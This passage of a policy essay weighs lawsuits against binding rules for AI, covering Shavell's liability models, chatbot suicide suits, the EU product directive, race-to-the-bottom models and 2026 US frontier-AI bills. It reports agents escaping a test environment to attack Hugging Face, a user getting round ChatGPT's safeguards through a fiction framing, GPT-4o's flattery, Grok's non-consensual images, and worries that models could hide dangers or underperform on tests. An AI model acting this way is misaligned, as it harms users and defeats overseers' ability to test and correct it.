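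They support some regulation of AI. They want more disclosure from developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They also want safety regulation where market forces are too weak to prevent accidents. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, likewise describes regulation of AI in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing as feasible and already under way. Their position is therefore compatible with many new rules on how AI is used, and with some of the disclosure that California now requires.

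Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to laws that restrict who may build or release a capable model. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged them on this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI is normal at all. He accepted that it was changing the labour market slowly, but argued that it could develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation, including a ban on selling some products.

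Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has: it acts on predicted harm that has not yet been seen, it restricts someone other than the person who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, which came three weeks later, had all three to a large degree. A statute passed by Congress would not bypass the normal lawmaking process.

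They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend partly on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI models are widely known. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, keeping a dangerous model off the market gives society a few months, which it should use to repair software and protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could help defenders prepare.

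Kapoor and Narayanan call this programme resilience. It would cost public money and need many agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the federal government is not known for being good at such work. That is a problem for anyone who uses their argument to oppose new laws. Without the investment, a hospital would still be running weak software when attackers got better tools, and no product-liability suit against an AI developer would fix that in time.

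Some critics reject Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is normal technology but accept much of their policy. The essay *AI is not normal technology*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. Even then, they would expect practical obstacles outside the laboratory to limit what such systems could do.

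### When lawsuits work and when rules work

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), named four factors that affect whether liability or regulation is likely to work better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

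Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) turns the argument into mathematics. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best result for society comes from minimising

*x + p(x) × h*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm that faces only lawsuits will minimise

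*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the firm owns. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, since the firm cannot pay more than it has. If victims always sue and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are the same. The firm then takes the right amount of care without a regulator telling it what to do. Otherwise it takes too little.

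A hypothetical firm worth $10 billion faces a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of harm, which it could remove by spending $300 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would be $700 million better off if the firm took the precaution. But the firm can lose no more than $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million. The precaution would cost the firm $200 million more than it saved, so the firm will not take it. The firm would have to be worth at least $30 billion for the threat of a lawsuit to make the precaution worthwhile.

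Now suppose the same firm faces a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 million of harm. It could pay in full, so its expected liability equals the expected harm of $500,000. The firm will buy a precaution that would remove the risk if it costs less than this and refuse it if it costs more, which is what society should want. But this result depends on victims suing. If only half of them would, the firm's expected liability falls to $250,000, and it will refuse a $400,000 precaution that was worth having.

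The largest AI developers come closer to meeting Shavell's condition about payment than the firm in the illustration does. OpenAI is valued at more than $1 trillion, so on paper its shareholders would bear the whole cost of a $100 billion judgment. But much of that value rests on hopes of future profit and could disappear after a disaster. A smaller laboratory could not pay such a judgment, and an engineered pandemic could cost more than any company is worth.

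Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an insurer that charges a premium based on risk makes the firm pay its expected losses gradually, before any accident. The law has to require the insurance because a firm has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay anyway. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that firms behave this way, and that compulsory insurance can help. However, insurers would have few AI disasters on which to base their prices. An insurance requirement would also be a new binding rule, so fixing liability this way would mean going beyond ordinary product law.

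Developers usually know their models better than officials do, and a hospital knows how its doctors use them, which generally favours liability over regulation. But Shavell argues that if firms underestimate a danger that a regulator understands better, they will take too little care even if they could pay for all the harm, and the regulator can correct the mistake by setting a standard. Intelligence agencies may know more than firms do about hostile hackers and weapons programmes. For example, a company could not have worked out the government's classified cybersecurity benchmark for itself.

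An AI developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends heavily on the kind of harm. A family suing over a chatbot can demand the record of its conversations, but a business that loses money to an AI-assisted hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. Shavell expected the same difficulty with health and environmental hazards, where harm may be hard to trace or may fall on many people at once. Even when victims can identify the developer, it may blame the criminal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go further and protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from negligence and similar claims over their users' misuse. They would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil rights statutes.

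Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that liability costs less to administer than regulation because a court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check companies that may never hurt anyone. This is a strong reason not to inspect every business that uses a chatbot, but it matters much less for frontier models, which only a few companies make. Setting one rule for all of those companies would also waste less. In Shavell's model, a uniform standard makes safe firms spend too much on safety and dangerous firms too little, but the error shrinks when the firms pose similar risks.

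Shavell usually recommends combining liability with regulation. With liability in the background, the compulsory standard can be lower, because the threat of a lawsuit leads more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. If firms can seldom pay damages or are seldom sued, liability contributes little, and regulation has to provide nearly all the incentive to take care. His analysis therefore supports ordinary product law for most customers' injuries, but gives little support to relying on it alone for a catastrophe. Product law also fits poorly when a model does harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, although a victim could still allege negligence.

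### The lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have begun to test how far product law reaches. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and she said he had become obsessed with one of the characters. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let Garcia pursue product-liability claims about the service's design.

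The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* mattered because software makers can argue that they provide a service or publish ideas, and that product law therefore does not apply. But Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case ended without a jury verdict or a ruling from a higher court.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they accuse the company of selling a defective product and failing to warn them of known dangers. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied that he had broken its terms of use and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. If a court accepts the terms-of-use defence, a company could avoid some responsibility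 by prohibiting the conversations in which its product is most dangerous.

The most damaging allegation concerns OpenAI's own monitoring. In *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a summary of the complaint, the public defender Orlins writes that the company's system flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The conversations still continued. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got round its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. A court would have to decide between these claims. If the figures are right, OpenAI had the information it needed and did too little with it, and negligence law is good at examining that kind of failure.

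In November 2025 seven more families sued OpenAI in California, four over suicides and three over harmful delusions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit over her daughter's death. The network has also covered the state of Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The claims have also spread beyond mental health. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They argue that it was, in effect, practising medicine without a licence. This is close to what supporters of ordinary law have in mind. Rules about who may give medical treatment apply whether the advice comes from a person or a program, though it will be harder to decide who was practising when it comes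 from a program.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it alerted nobody. They want damages and a court order restricting children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. A judge who granted that order would be imposing something like pre-release review on one company, but would have no technical staff to supervise it and no power over the company's competitors.

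The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has also acted. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The agency issued the order under its power to study an industry. Such a study can lead to enforcement, but the order did not require any company to change its product.

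All of these families could identify the company, and most had a record of what the chatbot wrote. The suits are therefore good evidence that existing law can reach consumer harm, but they show little about how courts would handle a cyberattack or an epidemic whose source was in doubt.

### Europe's new law on defective products

The European Union has rewritten its ordinary product law so that it clearly covers software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

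The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complex system. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume it. A company also remains liable for defects in updates it controls, even if the model was safe when sold.

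Under the directive, claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work. A business that loses money because of an AI agent's mistake must still rely on its contract or on national law. The directive also cannot make a bankrupt developer pay, so the first half of the worked example would have the same outcome under it.

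The reform supports the view that lawmakers can deal with much AI harm without an AI statute, since its rules cover AI along with other products, such as lawnmowers. But lawmakers had to rewrite product law substantially before it fitted AI well. The United States has no equivalent federal law, although a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products.

### How three faulty products got fixed

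Supporters of ordinary law often assume that several pressures will work together. Past cases can show which of those pressures led companies to fix their products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it far too flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger or doubts. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and the customers who tried the update seemed to like it.

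Users soon posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Public complaints and the company's own monitoring led to the fix without help from a court or regulator, and faster than any lawsuit could have. The episode gives less support to the idea that customers reward safety, because their initial approval was one reason OpenAI released the faulty version.

Lawsuits led to many of the protections that chatbot companies introduced for minors. Character.AI announced new safeguards when Garcia sued, and a year later said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Thubron attributes several changes at OpenAI to the Raine suit, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18. The company relaxed some of its other restrictions on mental health a month later. Press scrutiny led to a change at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters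 reported on internal Meta guidelines that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

These changes came after deaths, and they may not have been enough. Mathias Habib died months after OpenAI had tightened its rules for teenagers. In October 2025, while cases were still in court, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. The law regulates a use of AI, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it is also a new law about AI.

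Grok, xAI's chatbot, harmed many people who had never used it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly naked. Grok posted the pictures publicly. The victims who weren't users could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Victims and journalists publicised the pictures, and governments then put pressure on xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which lets it fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened another. xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop everyone from editing pictures of real people in this way.

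Regulators therefore deserve most of the credit for the repair, and they relied on laws about online platforms and abusive images that cover much more than AI. Those laws had gaps, and Britain rushed to bring into force a new offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had approved the year before. The repair was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok again in February, it still produced sexualised pictures of people, even after the reporters told it the subjects did not consent.

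## The case for binding rules on frontier models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for binding rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The group included people from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to keep safe, and capabilities spread.

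A developer can predict fairly well how far a larger model's overall error will fall, but not which new skills the model will gain. Users may also find abilities that the developer missed, by giving the model tools or prompting it in a new way. Later events have partly confirmed this. Companies now know which kinds of danger to look for, and OpenAI had defined a Critical level for cybersecurity well before Astra reached it. But the bigger surprises have come from what models did with their skills. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

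The weakness in Fable 5 showed that deployed models are still hard to keep safe, though Astra's resistance to jailbreaks suggests the task is less hopeless than it looked in 2023.

The claim that AI capabilities spread has held up best, and China's open-weight models are evidence for it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments should act before a model is released, because nobody can recall it once copies are circulating. But this spread also weakens their case, because it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that restrictions gain only a few months.

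Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards with the help of outside experts, require developers to register and report, and gain enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. Developers would have to assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release it on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The group thought self-regulation was a useful start but probably would not be enough, and warned that licensing could entrench the largest companies. Most of the bills now before Congress follow this plan. The plan concentrated on the decision to release a model, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype.

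### Why competition might defeat good intentions

Competition can lead developers to skip safety work even when all of them would rather do it. In the example below, two developers each decide whether to test a new model fully or skip the tests and release it sooner. The table shows each developer's profit, using invented numbers.

| | B tests fully | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 13 |
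| **A skips tests** | A gets 13, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B tests, A makes 13 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A makes 7 by skipping and 4 by testing. A makes 3 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and make 7 each. They would have made 10 each if both had tested. The table also leaves out harm to strangers, which would make the outcome worse for society than for the two companies.

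A penalty can reverse the choice if the developer's expected cost is more than 3. That expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A fine of 20 with a one-in-five chance of detection costs 4 on average, so both developers test. If the chance drops to one in ten, the same fine costs 2 on average, and both skip testing again. A law with large fines and few inspections could therefore change very little.

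Lost sales would work just as well as a fine. If a company known to skip tests lost more than 3 in business, both developers would test without a law. This is the simplest case for self-governance, but it holds only for tests whose absence would drive customers away, which excludes most of the work that protects the public at large.

Another possible defence of self-governance is that developers release models repeatedly. Suppose two developers both test their models until one skips testing, after which neither tests again. The first to skip gains 3 in that round but loses 3 in every later round. A developer that values each round at least half as much as the one before it will keep testing. But this works only if the developers can see each other's conduct and expect the competition to continue. A developer that believes the next model will settle the race has little reason to keep testing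 for the sake of later rounds.

The game also shows why opponents of American regulation worry about China. If a penalty applies only to A, then A tests and makes 4 while B skips testing and makes 13. A would have done better with no law. Supporters of binding rules can answer, though not from the table alone, that testing costs much less in practice than in the game, or that governments should negotiate similar rules abroad.

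In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

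Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can draw level by cutting its safety to *s* − Δ. It will want to do so if

*s − Δ > (1 − e) × s*,

which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore cannot be safer than Δ/*e* without being overtaken, unless its lead is larger than the enmity, in which case it can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the teams hate each other so much that a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster, the chance rises to 80 per cent. When the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions at all.

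Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, or when teams know more about their rivals' capabilities. The second result complicates the case for disclosure. Developers in the repeated game can keep a bargain only if they can see each other's testing, but in the race, seeing how close a rival has come pushes a team to cut corners. A disclosure law might therefore work better if it required companies to publish what they do about safety rather than how quickly their unreleased models are improving.

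The paper's model assumes that the race ends with one winner, whereas AI companies overtake each other repeatedly and sell competing products for years. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with strong rivals close behind, which would be surprising in the race the paper describes. But the paper may become more relevant if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. According to a policy framework quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), such acceleration would increase competitive pressure on companies and countries.

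### Developers who ask for rules

Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Such requests became much more frequent in 2026. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

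In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, says it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. That is a much weaker request than a demand to slow down now. Whitesides responded by co-sponsoring the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves.

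On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace.

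President Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. One answer to his question comes from the two-developer game, in which each company makes 7 when both skip tests and 10 when both test. Neither would gain by testing alone, so each would sensibly vote for a penalty that bound them both.

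A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies would benefit from rules that lock in their lead. Strict rules might also be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new one. Legislators have tried to address this objection by exempting smaller developers. In the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has lighter duties, mainly publishing a report on the model and reporting serious incidents. The costs would therefore fall mostly on the companies suspected of wanting protection from competitors.

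### The suspicion about state laws

Many state legislators and safety campaigners fear that companies want weak federal rules to displace stronger state ones. OpenAI has given them some grounds for this fear. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's S.B. 53 before it became law, although the company would have to obey it.

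In June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter of 16 June that the technology industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures. One signatory was the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, whose AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House told Utah's senators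 in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The narrowed clause would still have stopped states from creating new duties for developers on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the pre-emption clause.

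Trahan reversed her position in November. Her new outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and displace only those that protect them less. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require fewer audits but faster incident reports than the federal law, and a company could go to court over the comparison.

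Companies have a legitimate reason to want a single national rule, since fifty different ones could be expensive to follow. So far that cost looks modest, because the frontier laws already passed have similar requirements. If it grew, a federal law could fairly replace state rules, provided it was at least as demanding. The companies' sincerity will be easier to judge when they have to choose between a strong federal bill that leaves state laws alone and no federal bill. The Accord they signed in September did not test their sincerity, because it is voluntary and leaves state laws in place.

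### Who would test, and who could stop a release

By early December 2026 Congress had several serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. It notes that none of the three would displace stronger state laws. Two narrower bills deal with government review and emergency shutdown.

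| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who examines models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July bill; Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November | Independent verifiers, licensed by the government | A dangerous model; in the July bill, one posing an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
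| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Independent verifiers | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A release, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | No outside examiner; companies report incidents | A system already in use, after a serious incident |

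The sponsors disagree most about who should do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, said in November that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. He has a point about weapons, since officials cannot share everything they know with a private laboratory. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would divide the work. An aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This seems more sensible than giving either side all the testing.

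The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main proposals. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and developers would write their own safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements. Under the July version, verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That version defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A verifier would have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an epidemic, for example, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

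The July bill defined the government's power to stop a model much more precisely. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written finding, and could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. Anthropic had none of these protections in the dispute over Fable 5, so a company that fears arbitrary decisions by officials might be better off under this law than under the present voluntary system.

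Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An approval system puts the burden on the company, whereas an emergency power requires the government to notice and prove the danger in time. But a slow agency could keep a harmless model off the market. The American AI Security Act limits delay by giving the NSA 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model. That protects companies from an overworked agency, but a model could also go on sale because nobody had time to examine it.

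#### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that apply only when a model is released don't address harm it causes during testing or while helping the company's own engineers. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before both internal and external use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made companies explain how they decide on internal use, report catastrophic risks that arise from it, and suspend that use if the Commerce Secretary ordered them to. Its definition of a reportable incident included loss of control over a model.

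Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, but their bill might not cover a repeat of it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that threshold could exempt a new model during its first months on sale. Where the bill applied, companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

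The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating what happens inside a company. Under it, CAISI could limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into building them, and could require people to keep meaningful oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Of these bills, the Act comes closest to the pacing that Amodei and the employees asked for. But officials would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce a limit on its growth, and developers would have an incentive to have their models score badly on the tests.

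#### Penalties, lawsuits and delays

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This would help victims that can identify the developer, as Hugging Face could. The July FRONTIER Act relied instead on fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One continuing violation would cost at most $365 million a year. That is a small sum for a company valued at more than $1 trillion, and perhaps less than it would gain by skipping the required work. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

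All of these systems would take time to set up. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, so developers could release several generations of models before the SAFE AI Act's evaluators started work. But shorter deadlines would give the agency less time to hire qualified staff and find out which tests are meaningful.

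### The case for stopping altogether

Some people think even the strongest of these bills would be too weak, partly because an evaluator can block a model only if tests reveal the danger, and a sufficiently capable model might hide it. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, to Russian roulette.

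Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most uncompromising case for binding rules in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot be sure what goals an AI system has, because they train it without designing those goals in detail. A system much more capable than people could resist correction, and people might not survive a first serious mistake to learn from it, as engineers ordinarily learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by monitoring large collections of AI chips. If they are right, fines and audits are badly inadequate. But their conclusion depends on strong claims about systems that nobody has built, and many researchers think developers will be able to detect and correct bad goals during development.

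A new American group called Irreplaceable makes a more practical argument. In early December it began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The group's model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. This argument assumes that Congress moves more slowly than AI developers, and people can accept it without believing that superintelligence would be fatal.

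Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI already gives GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies' computers. The ban might therefore cover products that people use today if a court treated any one criterion as sufficient, but it might come too late if a system had to meet all of them.

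Other Democrats would let work continue on strict conditions. Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and to renew it every ten years. She would also require federal approval before high-risk systems are released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains.

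The competition problem is worse for a halt than for a testing rule. A developer that secretly continued after everyone else stopped could gain an enormous lead, so a halt would need larger penalties and better inspections. An American halt would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up unless their government agreed to one too. Supporters can reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that both countries have reason to fear losing control of AI. Even so, a halt that anyone could trust would need inspection tools that do not yet exist. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier asked governments to develop them.

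### The Congress of 2027

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. Eleven bills from the original Obernolte–Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee.

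Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to help. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. The Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate.

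Some Republicans already support binding rules. Moran co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, and Celeste Maloy of Utah backs the SAFE AI Act. In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block an unsafe model, and a company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state laws. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revised bill, which protects stronger state laws.

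Democrats also have to settle disagreements among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. Democrats have a reason to act, since 64 per cent of Americans said in a September poll by AP and the research group NORC that AI was developing too fast. But voters who think so might be satisfied by audits, a licensing system or a complete halt, and members of Congress have proposed all three.

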